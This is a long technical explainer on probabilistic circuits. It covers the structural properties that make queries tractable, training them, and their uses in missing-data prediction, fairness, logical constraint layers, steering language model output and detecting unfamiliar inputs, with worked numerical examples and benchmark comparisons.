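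The earlier triage model is deterministic if we write it as a circuit. Its sum node has one part for patients with the disease and another for patients without it, and the value of D always rules out one of the two. The new circuit isn't deterministic, because a patient with any set of readings could belong to either group.

Taking maxima in such a circuit can give the wrong answer. Suppose a hospital has three groups of patients, with shares of 40, 30 and 30 per cent. Nobody in the largest group has the disease, and everybody in the other two does. A patient is therefore more likely than not to have the disease, with a probability of 60 per cent, but taking the maximum selects the largest single group and gives the answer "no disease".

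Some questions require both summing and maximising. For example, a doctor who asks which combination of symptoms is most common, whatever the disease, needs to sum over the disease and maximise over the symptoms. Vergari and colleagues point out that this is NP-hard even for the simple kind of model in the earlier triage example, once it has many symptoms. It becomes easy if the values of the symptoms alone leave at most one positive input at each relevant sum node. But a circuit that had this property for every set of variables and allowed every combination of readings would have to treat all its variables as independent, so it wouldn't be useful. The developer therefore has to know which variables the doctors will ask about.

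An exact most probable explanation can also be a poor summary. In an example from Peharz, a quantity has a 99.9 per cent chance of coming from a wide bell curve around −10 and a 0.1 per cent chance of coming from an extremely narrow one around 9. The narrow curve has the higher peak, so the most probable explanation is 9, although the true value is nearly always close to −10. If a guess close to the truth is good enough, the average of −9.98 is a much better answer.

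### Multiplying two circuits

Other questions involve two functions. The fairness query in the earlier section, for instance, requires the average prediction of a model f for patients in a given age group. If p is the distribution of those patients' readings, the average is Σ p(x) f(x). When f is also a circuit, the computer can build a circuit for the product p × f and, if that circuit is decomposable, sum it over all the readings.

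Suppose that p and f both have a product node at the output, and that both nodes separate temperature from the other readings. If x₁ stands for the other readings and x₂ for the temperature, then

p₁(x₁) p₂(x₂) × f₁(x₁) f₂(x₂) = (p₁ f₁)(x₁) × (p₂ f₂)(x₂)

and the result is again a product of parts with no variable in common. Two sum nodes are no harder, because the computer can multiply each part of one by each part of the other. The new circuit has at most about |p| × |f| connections, where |p| and |f| are the numbers of connections in the original circuits.

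This fails if the circuits divide the variables differently. If p separates F from D and T, but f separates D from T and F, then p groups T with D and f groups T with F. In general, the product can't be regrouped into parts that share no variables, and computing it as a decomposable circuit is #P-hard.

A circuit is structured-decomposable if all its products over the same variables divide them in the same way. A variable tree describes these divisions. For the triage model, the tree might first separate F from D and T, then D from T. Two smooth circuits that use the same variable tree are compatible, so a computer can multiply them efficiently.

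Some functions, such as decision trees, are compatible with any smooth and decomposable circuit. Each path through a tree is a list of conditions on single variables, which the computer can regroup to match however the circuit divides the variables. Suppose a tree predicts that patients with a positive test and a fever need 30 minutes of a doctor's time and everyone else needs 10. The triage circuit gives the first combination a probability of 0.182, so the average time is 10 + 20 × 0.182 = 13.64 minutes. The calculation is still exact and fast with a hundred readings and a much larger collection of trees.

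The table below lists the main queries and the properties sufficient for each. The complexities are for circuits with simple input distributions, and the properties in the last two rows apply to both circuits.

| Query | Properties | Cost grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a complete set of readings | Normalised | \|p\| |
| Probability with some readings missing, or given other readings | Smooth, decomposable | \|p\| |
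| Average of each variable | Smooth, decomposable | \|p\| |
| Most probable explanation | Decomposable, deterministic | \|p\| |
| Most probable values of some variables, with others summed out | Smooth, decomposable, deterministic for the chosen variables | \|p\| |
| Entropy (how uncertain the distribution is) | Smooth, decomposable, deterministic | \|p\| |
| Average of one circuit's value under another | Compatible | \|p\| × \|q\| |
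| Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions | Compatible, deterministic | \|p\| × \|q\| |

### From a query to a structure

Researchers used to work out an algorithm for each such query separately, often for one kind of model at a time. In 2021, Vergari, Choi and colleagues replaced this with a general procedure in *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations for Probabilistic Inference*. They break a query into sums, products, powers, quotients, logarithms and exponentials, followed by a final sum or integral over the variables. For each operation, they prove which properties its inputs need and which its output will have. The developer can then work backwards from the query to the properties the original circuits need.

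Suppose the hospital fits one circuit, p, to last winter's patients and another, q, to this winter's, and wants to measure how much the two groups differ. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

The computer would divide p by q, take the logarithm, multiply by p and sum over all the readings. Working backwards gives the conditions.

1. The final sum needs a smooth and decomposable circuit.
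2. To get one by multiplying p by the logarithm, those two circuits must be compatible.
3. The logarithm needs a smooth, decomposable and deterministic circuit as its input.
4. The quotient has these properties if p and q are compatible and both deterministic.

The hospital therefore has to train both circuits with the same variable tree and make both deterministic. It should make these choices before training the first circuit.

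Determinism is necessary here because the logarithm of a sum usually isn't a sum of logarithms. The problem disappears if only one term is positive. For example, log(0.3a + 0.7b) is log 0.3 + log a when b is zero. Without determinism, computing the logarithm as a decomposable circuit is #P-hard. Exponentials are even harder because the exponential of a product doesn't separate into simpler exponentials, and determinism doesn't help with that. The largest class of circuits with a known fast method for computing exponentials is quite small.

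The list of operations is short because a function can pass through a circuit layer by layer only if it turns both sums and products into sums or products of simpler terms. Vergari and colleagues show that the only continuous functions that do this are multiplication by a constant, powers, logarithms and exponentials. Even these may need determinism or another restriction to work on a whole circuit.

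On circuits trained on 20 public datasets, the method completed most calculations in less than a second. The slowest was the divergence for a DNA dataset, which took about 65 seconds and produced an intermediate circuit with more than three million connections. A program written specially for this divergence took about 220 seconds on the same data, although it was up to ten times faster on smaller circuits. For entropy, the specialised program was far faster on all the circuits. The main benefit of the general method is that it also produced algorithms for queries that had none, such as Rényi's alpha divergence, a family of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence as a limiting case.

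This procedure is the closest thing the field has to a design rule for deriving a structure from a requirement. An engineer who can write a requirement in terms of these operations can read off a set of properties sufficient to compute it exactly. If an operation is intractable, the procedure also shows where an approximation is necessary. But many circuits have the same properties, and the procedure doesn't determine which one fits the patient data best.

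Later work covers more kinds of query. *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* (2023) adds maximisation and allows sums over variables at any point in the calculation, not just at the end. *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (2024) extends the approach to circuits that replace ordinary addition and multiplication with other operations. The resulting framework has three basic operations and covers both logical and probabilistic circuits.

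### Learning a circuit from data

A developer has to choose the circuit's structure and then its parameters, which are the weights and the input distributions. Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a common way to set the parameters. It first estimates which part of each sum node every training example came from, then adjusts the parameters to match those estimates. In the triage circuit, EM estimates which group each patient belongs to. Suppose the training data contain four patients.

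| Patient | Disease | Test | Fever | Estimated chance of being in the first group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Positive | Yes | 0.991 |
| 2 | Yes | Positive | Missing | 0.969 |
| 3 | No | Positive | No | 0.125 |
| 4 | No | Negative | No | 0.004 |

Each estimate is the first product's share of the circuit's value. For patient 1, the first product contributes 0.1512 of the total of 0.1526, which gives 0.991. The new weight of the first group is the average of the four estimates:

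(0.991 + 0.969 + 0.125 + 0.004) / 4 = 0.52

The chance of disease in the first group becomes (0.991 + 0.969) / 2.089, or 0.94. Patient 2's temperature is missing, so it counts as 0.7 of a fever in the first group, because the group's current chance of fever is 0.7. The new chance of fever is (0.991 + 0.969 × 0.7) / 2.089, or 0.80.

After this update to all the parameters, the circuit gives the four records a joint probability about twelve times as high as before. The computer repeats the update until the improvements become very small. No update can make the training data less probable, but the process may stop at a solution that is not the best. The process can also fit a small dataset much too closely. Here, the update puts the chance of a positive test in the first group at 99.8 per cent, but four patients are too few to justify that estimate.

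Deterministic circuits are easier to train. If the sum node separates patients by a recorded diagnosis, each patient's group is already known, so with complete records the computer can find the best weights by counting.

A developer can translate an existing graphical model into a circuit or learn the circuit's structure from a table of data. A well-known method for learning the structure is LearnSPN, which Robert Gens and Pedro Domingos published in 2013. It looks for groups of variables that seem independent and joins them with a product node. If it finds none, it divides the patients into clusters of similar cases and joins those with a sum node. It then repeats the process on each smaller table. The resulting circuit is smooth and decomposable by construction, but the method relies on statistical tests and clustering, which can miss real relationships between variables.

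*Probabilistic Neural Circuits* (2024) attributes most recent advances to a different approach, in which developers start with a circuit that has far more parameters than it seems to need and train it by gradient methods on graphics processors. People train ordinary neural networks in much the same way, but the circuit's structure keeps the chosen queries tractable throughout. The required properties limit which training methods a developer can use. For example, LearnSPN doesn't produce a deterministic circuit unless modified.

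Early circuits were slow on graphics processors because their connections are sparse and irregular. Peharz says his first practical implementation was about 50 times slower than an ordinary network of comparable size. A later design, einsum networks, groups many small sums and products into a few large operations, which reduced the slowdown to about a factor of five. He thinks specialised code could eliminate the remaining slowdown.

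Developers no longer have to write that code themselves. *Scaling Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) introduced PyJuice, a library for training and inference that is designed to train large circuits efficiently. Vergari and colleagues used Juice, an older library written in the programming language Julia, for their experiments with composed queries. Developers can also build and train circuits with cirkit, an open-source Python library that uses PyTorch, a standard tool for neural networks.

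## What reliability does exact inference deliver, and what does it leave out?

A circuit gives exact answers about the distribution it has learned. Developers have used this to make predictions from incomplete records, learn from biased decisions, enforce logical rules and steer the text a language model generates. Each use also depends on an assumption that developers can't check with the circuit.

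### Predicting from incomplete records

A hospital may already have a good model that needs complete records. It can keep that model, f, and train a circuit, p, on the readings alone. When some readings are missing, the program averages the model's prediction over all the values they might have had:

E[f] = Σ p(missing | observed) × f(observed, missing)

This average is called the expected prediction. Take the decision tree from the previous section, which predicts that patients with a positive test and a fever need 30 minutes of a doctor's time and everyone else needs 10. A patient tests positive, but nobody has taken the temperature. The triage circuit gives such a patient a 58.7 per cent chance of a fever, so the expected prediction is

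0.587 × 30 + 0.413 × 10 = 21.7 minutes

Imputation fills the gap with a single value. This would give 10 minutes if that value is "no fever", the most common among all patients, or 30 minutes if it is "fever", the more probable value after a positive test.

*Handling Missing Data in Decision Trees* (Khosravi, Vergari and colleagues, 2020) applies this exact calculation to single trees and to forests, which combine many trees. For each leaf of a tree, the circuit computes the probability that a patient with the observed readings belongs there. The program then multiplies each probability by that leaf's prediction and adds up the results.

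Other models are harder to average. *On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions* (Khosravi, Choi and colleagues, 2019) gives a fast, exact method for regression circuits, which predict a number, if they have the same variable tree as p. For classifiers that turn a score into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), the problem is NP-hard even with a shared tree, so the program has to approximate the average.

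The simplest approximation applies the sigmoid to the average score. Suppose a missing reading would make the score either −2 or 6, with equal probability. The average score is 2, which gives a probability of 88 per cent. The correct probability is 56 per cent, the average of the sigmoid's values at −2 and 6. A first-order approximation still gave more accurate labels than imputation on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, but a label can be correct even when its probability is far off.

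On four regression datasets, Khosravi and colleagues found that exact expected predictions generally had smaller errors than four kinds of imputation, one of which filled in the most probable combination of missing values according to the same circuit. They also used the method to study a model of yearly health insurance costs. On average, the model predicted $31,355 for smokers and $8,741 for non-smokers, but only $974 more for women than for men. For female smokers with one child, it predicted an average of $30,974 in the south-east of the United States and $27,250 in the south-west. The dataset contained only four such women in the south-east and three in the south-west, so these two averages depend heavily on how the circuit and the cost model generalise from other people.

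The later work on trees used the same insurance data and XGBoost, a popular program for building forests of decision trees. XGBoost uses missing values in its training data to learn which branch to follow when a value is missing. When values were missing only in use, XGBoost could not learn this, and expected predictions did better. When values were missing in both training and use, the two methods did about equally well until 40 per cent of the values were missing. Adjusting the predictions at the leaves to suit incomplete records did better than either method.

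In these tree experiments, the researchers deleted values at random. The theory also assumes that readings are missing at random, that the model f is the best possible one for complete records, and that the circuit describes the patients correctly. Suppose instead that staff skip the temperature for 10 per cent of patients with a fever and 60 per cent of those without. Among patients with a positive test and no recorded temperature, only 19 per cent would have a fever, and the correct prediction would be 13.8 minutes. The circuit would still predict 21.7 minutes. XGBoost might do better because it could learn the staff's habits from old records, at least until those habits changed.

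### Learning from unfair decisions

Sometimes the recorded labels are distorted. A court that wants to predict reoffending has records of who was arrested again, which also depend on where the police patrol. *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions* (Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck, 2020) treats the recorded label D as a distorted copy of a hidden fair label, D_f. The paper's circuit learns both the fair label and the distortion, then uses D_f for its predictions.

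The method assumes that the fair label D_f is independent of the protected attribute S, so both groups have the same rate of positive fair labels. It also assumes that, given D_f and S, the recorded label is independent of a person's other features. The top layers of the circuit enforce both assumptions. They have a separate part for each combination of D_f and S, and each part's weight is the product of one number for D_f and one for S.

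In their synthetic data, half of each group has a positive fair label. Biased decision-makers then record a positive label with these probabilities:

| | Minority group | Majority group |
|---|---|---|
| Fair label positive | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Fair label negative | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In the records, therefore, 45 per cent of the minority and 65 per cent of the majority have positive labels, although the fair rates are equal. The circuit recovered the fair labels well, and its accuracy was about 17 percentage points higher than a fairness-constrained logistic regression's. But the researchers had generated the data from a circuit that satisfied both assumptions.

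Real records can't confirm the assumptions in this way. For example, if we swap the two values of D_f throughout a trained circuit and adjust the weights to match, the circuit fits the records equally well but gives the opposite predictions. Choi and colleagues deal with this by starting training with D_f equal to D, on the reasonable view that a fair label should stay close to the recorded one. Without the second assumption, training could even return a hidden label unrelated to anyone's features.

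The first assumption can be wrong. If a disease affects half of older patients and a fifth of younger ones, a circuit that makes D_f independent of age will model the difference as bias by doctors. Equal rates are only one of several fairness criteria, which can conflict, and would be a bad choice here. The second assumption fails if, for example, the recorded features include language and doctors underestimate the illness of patients who speak the local language poorly.

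On records used to predict reoffending and income, the circuit fitted the data better than the other three fair probabilistic models and had the smallest difference between groups. A third dataset, on credit risk, had only 1,000 people, and the results were too noisy to rank the methods.

A good fit matters because even an exact fairness calculation is only about the model's distribution. Choi and colleagues give an example with a classifier that uses one feature, X, and the group:

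| Group | X | Prediction | Real share of the group | Share in a wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 70% | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 30% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 40% | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 60% | 50% |

The real average prediction is 0.65 for group 1 and 0.52 for group 0, but the wrong model gives exactly 0.55 for both. An auditor who relied on that model would certify an unfair classifier as perfectly fair, even with correct arithmetic.

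### Layers that enforce rules

A rule is easier to guarantee because it concerns the model's output, not the world. Suppose a network predicts two labels, A ("pneumonia") and B ("lung disease"), and the rule is that A implies B. The network gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.5, and treats them as independent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| A without B | 0.3 | 0 |
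| B without A | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.29 |

A constraint layer removes the 0.3 probability of the forbidden case, "A without B", and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, 0.7. The new probability of A is 0.3/0.7 = 0.43, and that of B is 0.5/0.7 = 0.71. No pair of independent probabilities could reproduce this distribution. If A and B were independent with these new values, "A without B" would still have a probability of 0.43 × 0.29, or about 12 per cent.

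Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, generalise this to hundreds of labels and complicated rules. Their layer computes

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

where q is a probabilistic circuit whose parameters come from the network, c is 1 if the labels y obey the rules and 0 if they don't, and Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Z usually has too many terms to add one by one, so the developer translates the rules into a circuit too. If this circuit is compatible with q, the computer can multiply the two and compute Z efficiently. However, some rules have no small circuit.

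Unlike an output filter, the layer is in place during training, so the network learns to give good probabilities after the rescaling. In the example, the rule reduced the probability of pneumonia from 0.6 to 0.43. If the developers had added the layer to a finished network, nothing would ensure that 0.43 was closer to the truth than 0.6.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the layer on several tasks where a valid answer must satisfy many conditions at once. In one, the network takes a map from the game Warcraft as input and must mark the path with the lowest total weight across a 12 × 12 grid. They compared the layer with an ordinary output layer and with the semantic loss, a training penalty for violating the conditions.

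| Task | Method | Exactly right | Obeys the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warcraft path | Ordinary layer | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| | Semantic loss | 59.4% | 61.2% |
| | Constraint layer | 78.2% | 100% |
| Path in a small grid | Ordinary layer | 5.6% | 7.0% |
| | Semantic loss | 28.5% | 75.2% |
| | Constraint layer | 37.6% | 100% |
| Ranking types of sushi | Ordinary layer | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| | Semantic loss | 15.0% | 69.8% |
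| | Constraint layer | 20.8% | 100% |

On the Warcraft maps, the ordinary network classified 97.7 per cent of the squares correctly, compared with 96.3 per cent with the constraint layer. But 43 per cent of the ordinary network's paths were broken, and a path with one missing square is useless. The penalty helped a lot on the two smaller tasks but never reached 100 per cent.

An answer that obeys every rule can still be wrong. Ahmed and colleagues also predicted the functions of genes, where the labels must respect a hierarchy of broader and narrower categories. Every prediction respected the hierarchy, but on the eight genetics datasets the complete set of labels was right for only 2 to 8 per cent of the examples. This was better than or about equal to the best earlier method, which also guaranteed consistency.

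### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A more serious objection concerns neuro-symbolic models in which a neural network extracts concepts from an image, such as "red light" and "pedestrian", and a logical layer then applies rules to them, such as "if there is a red light or a pedestrian, stop". The training data usually contain the correct actions but not the correct concepts.

If the network mistakes every pedestrian for a red light, the car still stops whenever it should and complies with the rule, so neither the loss nor the test score reveals the mistake. But if a developer reuses the network in an ambulance that is allowed to run red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive into pedestrians. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) call this a reasoning shortcut, a solution that fits the training labels as well as possible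 but uses the wrong concepts.

Each image in this example shows one of four situations: nothing, a red light, a pedestrian, or both. The network has to output "nothing" when there is nothing, or the car would stop for no reason. In each of the other three situations, it can output any of the three combinations that make the car stop. That gives 3³ = 27 ways to label every image correctly. Only one of them uses the right concepts, and the other 26 are shortcuts. More images of the same four situations won't rule out any shortcuts, because all 27 ways fit them.

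Fewer solutions fit the training labels if the architecture detects each concept separately, so that its output for red lights depends only on whether there is a red light. The network must then detect a red light when only a red light is present, and a pedestrian when only a pedestrian is present, which leaves only the correct solution. But this works only if the training data contain pedestrians without red lights. If every pedestrian appears with a red light, a network that never detects pedestrians also gets every training label right.

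Marconato and colleagues saw the same pattern in experiments. They trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic model to add two handwritten digits, with every combination of digits in the training data. Between 83 and 100 per cent of the accurate models had learned shortcuts, but none had when the architecture processed the two digits separately. Shortcuts appeared again when they trained models with this separate processing on only 16 of the 100 digit pairs.

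Another test used real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions. The model was DeepProbLog, whose logical layer guarantees that its predictions obey the rules. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect model, was 71.4 for actions but only 39.4 for concepts. Training it on labelled concepts as well raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2.

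*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a set of tests. On one digit-adding task, DeepProbLog scored 94 for the sums and 6 for the digits. Another task uses computer-generated traffic scenes to check what happens when the rules change, as in the ambulance example.

| Model | Actions, original rules | Concepts | Actions, changed rules |
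|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| Ordinary network | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| Network based on CLIP | 90 | 43 | 81 |

The first two models, which use explicit rules, lost fewer points than the ordinary network, although the ordinary network's scores varied a lot between training runs. A network without explicit rules performed best under the changed rules. It used CLIP, a model pretrained on a large collection of images and captions. That network's extracted concepts looked no better than the other models', so the concept score did not predict which model would perform best after the change.

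The most reliable remedy is to label the concepts, but this takes a lot of work, and the labels may be poor. In the driving data, labels were often wrong for the concepts that matter for left turns, and the model didn't learn those concepts properly even with them. A remedy that takes less work is to train on several tasks that use the same concepts. When Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog to predict both the sum and the product of two digits, its concept score was 99.8, compared with 0 for sums alone and 37.6 for products alone.

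Developers can also require the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts, which discourages it from merging a 2 with a 3. Another option is to add a term that encourages the network to use all the concepts. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) had already examined the limits of reconstruction and concept labels. In Marconato and colleagues' experiment with 16 pairs, reconstruction, the added term and labels for some of the digits each failed when used alone with DeepProbLog. Using all three together raised its concept score from 0.1 to 96.2, but the same combination reached only 47.2 for a model trained with the semantic loss.

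In 2024, Marconato and colleagues proposed a more modest remedy called BEARS, which tries to make a model uncertain about concepts that the labels don't determine. For example, a driving model could give "red light only" and "pedestrian only" a probability of 50 per cent each. A model that treats the two concepts as independent can't do this. If each concept has a probability of 50 per cent, "neither" gets 25 per cent, and the car might go. A joint distribution such as a circuit can represent the uncertainty while giving "neither" a probability of zero, so the car still stops.

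The most useful part of rsbench for designing a model is a program that counts shortcuts before any training. For a rule that tests whether three inputs are all true, it finds 6 shortcuts when the training data include every combination. With a single training example, it finds 48 or 336, depending on the example's label. A developer can therefore check whether another rule or more varied data would reduce the number of shortcuts. The program requires each input to have only one correct set of concepts and only one label under the rules. The real driving data don't meet these conditions.

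### Steering a language model

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to write advice that contains the word "ambulance" and is at most 50 words long. A language model writes one word at a time (strictly, one token), so it may reach the end without having used the word. To avoid this, the program needs to know at each step how likely every possible next word is to lead to a reply that meets the requirement. By the rules of probability, it should choose the next word w with a probability proportional to

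P(w | text so far) × P(requirement met | text so far, w)

The language model supplies the first factor. The second is a sum over all possible continuations, which is far too long to compute.

GeLaTo, a method from 2023, replaces the language model in the second factor with a hidden Markov model, a simple kind of circuit in which each word depends on a hidden state and each hidden state depends only on the previous one. Developers train it on text from the language model to imitate that model's distribution. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024) introduced GeLaTo's successor, Ctrl-G, which extends the idea to any requirement that a finite automaton can check. An automaton reads the text one word at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. The ambulance requirement needs just two states, one for when the word has appeared and one for when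 it hasn't.

The computer works backwards from the end of the reply. Let b_k(z, s) be the chance of meeting the requirement with k words left, when the next word's hidden state is z and the automaton is in state s. With no words left, it is 1 if the automaton accepts the text and 0 if it doesn't. Otherwise,

b_k(z, s) = Σ_w P(w | z) Σ_z′ P(z′ | z) b_{k−1}(z′, s′)

where s′ is the automaton's state after it reads w. With 4,096 hidden states, two automaton states and 50 words, this gives about 400,000 numbers, which the computer can calculate once and reuse throughout the reply.

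The result is exact for the hidden Markov model but only approximate for the language model. Suppose the language model gives "rest" a 70 per cent chance of being the next word and "call" a 30 per cent chance. The hidden Markov model estimates that "ambulance" has a 2 per cent chance of appearing later if the next word is "rest", and a 40 per cent chance if it is "call". Multiplying each word's probability by the matching estimate and rescaling gives "call" a probability of 90 per cent. If the language model's true chances of producing "ambulance" later were 10 and 30 per cent, the right probability would be 56 per cent. The program would choose "call" too often, and the advice might mention an ambulance sooner or more abruptly than it should.

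This error doesn't stop the program from meeting the requirement. As long as the hidden Markov model gives every possible text some probability, the second factor is zero only for words that make the requirement impossible to meet, and the program never chooses them. If one word remains and "ambulance" hasn't appeared, every other word has a probability of zero. The reply might then end "get some rest ambulance", which meets the requirement. So does "you do not need an ambulance", whatever the patient's condition. The guarantee covers only the form of the text, so the hospital still has to check whether the advice is good.

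Some requirements, such as that a reply should not be offensive, have no exact definition. TRACE, a method from 2025, also uses a hidden Markov model to look ahead, but it scores the continuations with a trained classifier. It then computes the exact average of these scores over the hidden Markov model's continuations. This can make offensive replies less likely, but it can't rule them out.

*Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) applies Ctrl-G during reinforcement learning, in a method called Ctrl-R. The developers describe several patterns of reasoning as automata. For each attempt at a problem, Ctrl-R picks one and steers the model to follow it, so that the model explores ways of reasoning it might rarely try by itself. The automaton can ensure that an attempt has the chosen form, but not that the reasoning is valid.

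Ctrl-R's hidden Markov model approximates the language model as it was before this training. As training changes the language model, the approximation may become less accurate and the steering worse, although the formal guarantee would still hold. Researchers have also coupled circuits to diffusion models, which generate images.

### Confident answers about unfamiliar inputs

Exact inference can make a wrong answer look certain. The earlier triage model described temperatures with two bell curves, one around 38 °C for patients with the disease and one around 37 °C for the rest. Suppose a nurse enters a normal temperature in Fahrenheit, 98.6. The reading is extremely improbable under both curves, but it is slightly closer to the one around 38. The model divides the tiny probability for disease by the sum of the probabilities for both groups, and outputs a diagnosis of disease with a chance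 of error below one in 10⁴⁰.

Circuits can be bad at recognising unfamiliar inputs even though they compute probabilities exactly, contrary to what many researchers had assumed. Ventola, Braun and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know*. They trained a circuit to classify photographs of house numbers, then gave it other kinds of pictures. They flagged an input as unfamiliar if the circuit's probabilities for the labels were too evenly spread. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of the house numbers, this method flagged only 24 per cent of the pictures from LSUN, a collection of scenes such as bedrooms and churches.

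Checking the probability that the circuit gives to the whole input instead would expose the Fahrenheit reading at once, but this check is less dependable for images. Suppose a model describes 1,000 values as independent bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The input with the highest probability density has every value at its average, and its density is about e⁵⁰⁰ times that of a typical example. Yet the model would practically never generate anything like it. A plain grey picture can therefore get a far higher density than a real photograph. Ventola and colleagues note that other deep generative models also have trouble separating unfamiliar data from familiar data.

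Their remedy adapts a method for neural networks called Monte Carlo dropout. A program runs the same network many times on the same input, randomly removing some connections each time, and treats large differences between the answers as a sign of uncertainty. In a circuit, one pass can compute the average and variance of these answers exactly, with no random runs. Suppose a sum node has two fixed inputs that contribute 0.15 and 0.05, and each connection stays with a probability of 0.8. The average is

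0.8 × (0.15 + 0.05) = 0.16

and the variance is

0.8 × 0.2 × (0.15² + 0.05²) = 0.004

which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.063. The computer passes such averages and variances upwards from the input nodes to the output. Parts of a circuit that share nodes lower down also have covariances, which have no simple formula in general, so some circuits need a workaround.

Ventola and colleagues call this tractable dropout inference. It works on a finished circuit without changing its parameters. Averaged over all thresholds, it improved the detection of unfamiliar pictures by a factor of 2.2 on two collections of small photographs and 2.7 on LSUN. Earlier remedies had larger drawbacks. One replaced each weight with a set of possible weights, which gives a range of probabilities but makes inference computationally demanding. Another added artificially altered examples to the training data.

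The variance is exact, but it measures how much an answer depends on individual connections. No theorem guarantees that it will be high for an unfamiliar input, and the developer has to choose how many connections to remove. The hospital can catch the Fahrenheit reading more simply by rejecting any temperature above 45°C. Nobody can write an equally simple check for photographs, so a circuit that classifies them still needs tests on the kinds of unfamiliar photographs it is likely to receive.

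## How much accuracy do tractable models give up?

On text and images, circuits still fit the data less well than neural generative models do, and exact inference can't make up for a poor fit. Lipschitz networks also lose accuracy to get their certificates, but circuits lose it for different reasons. Part of the loss comes from the structural rules that make exact inference possible. Part seems to come from training, so better training methods might recover it.

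### Scores on text and images

A model needs −log₂ p bits to encode an example to which it assigns probability p, so fewer bits mean a better fit. In *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025) compared their circuits with neural models on several standard datasets.

| Data | Measure | Circuit | Neural model |
|---|---|---|---|
| text8 | Bits per character | 1.57 | At most 1.47 |
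| LM1B | Perplexity | 190 | At most 40 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 pixels | Bits per dimension | 4.62 | 3.72 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | Bits per dimension | 4.33 | 3.40 |

The text8 dataset contains only the letters a to z and spaces, so random guessing would take 4.75 bits per character. A difference of 0.10 bits per character adds up to about 26 bits over a 256-character passage, so the neural model assigns a typical passage of that length about 50 million times as much probability as the circuit does.

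LM1B contains sentences split into tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token. The circuit's perplexity of 190 means that its predictions of the next token are as uncertain, on average, as a random pick from 190 equally likely tokens.

For images, a dimension is one colour value of one pixel, which takes 8 bits uncompressed. A 32 × 32 image has 3,072 dimensions, so it takes 3,072 bytes uncompressed. The circuit would compress an average image to about 1,770 bytes, and the neural model would compress it to about 1,430.

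Both neural text scores come from a diffusion model, which generates text by gradually correcting or filling in a corrupted passage. It can't compute the exact probability of a text, only an upper limit on the number of bits, so its true score may be better than the table shows. The circuit's score is exact. The neural models also date from 2021 to 2024, so today's best systems are probably further ahead. But the circuit generated 256 characters in 0.017 seconds, about 200 times faster than an older diffusion model that scored slightly worse.

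The image circuits model patches of 8 × 8 pixels. Adding up the bits for an image's 16 patches treats the patches as independent. If one patch were missing, such a circuit could calculate that patch's distribution exactly, but the surrounding patches would not affect the result.

Shao and Liu (2026), in *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, report a more recent score of 4.64 bits on 32 × 32 images, treating each image as four independent patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Their circuit has 512 hidden states at each point, compared with 16,384 in Zhang and colleagues' largest image circuit. The whole-image circuits they cite scored between 5.09 and 5.29 bits, but the training methods differ too much to tell whether using patches helps or hurts.

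These scores also limit how wrong a circuit's exact answers can be. The average number of bits a model needs is the unavoidable randomness of the data plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model. If that divergence is d bits, the circuit's probability for any event is wrong by at most √(0.35d). A triage circuit with a divergence of 0.01 bits per patient would therefore misjudge how common fever is by at most 6 percentage points, although its error could be larger within a small group of patients. The image circuit's divergence is at least 2,765 bits per image, so the formula guarantees nothing. The circuit might still answer a particular question correctly, but the developer would have to check that separately.

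### Larger circuits

Zhang and colleagues improved their scores mainly by making circuits larger. Their text circuits are hidden Markov models, which ordinarily need h² weights for h states, one for each possible step from one state to the next. A Monarch matrix reduces this to 2h^(3/2) weights by arranging the states in a square grid and mixing them first along one direction, then along the other. Every state can still influence every other. For 262,144 states, the number of weights falls from about 69 billion to 268 million.

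This allowed the researchers to increase the number of states for text8 sixteenfold, from 32,768 to 524,288, which reduced the score by only 0.12 bits per character, from 1.69 to 1.57. On LM1B, perplexity fell from 321 to 190. The circuit remains smooth and decomposable, so it can answer the same queries as before. Memory is becoming the next obstacle, because training has to store the value of every state at every position.

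### Mixing probabilities

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, looked for the causes of the gap by comparing circuits with transformers one token at a time. A hidden Markov model predicts the next token by averaging over its hidden states z:

P(next | text) = Σ P(z | text) P(next | z)

An average of the states' predictions can't give a token a higher probability than the state that favors it most. Suppose there are two states and four tokens. Each state's probabilities add up to one, so the highest probabilities the four tokens can reach add up to at most two. Across different contexts, the model can be nearly certain of two of the tokens, but not of all four.

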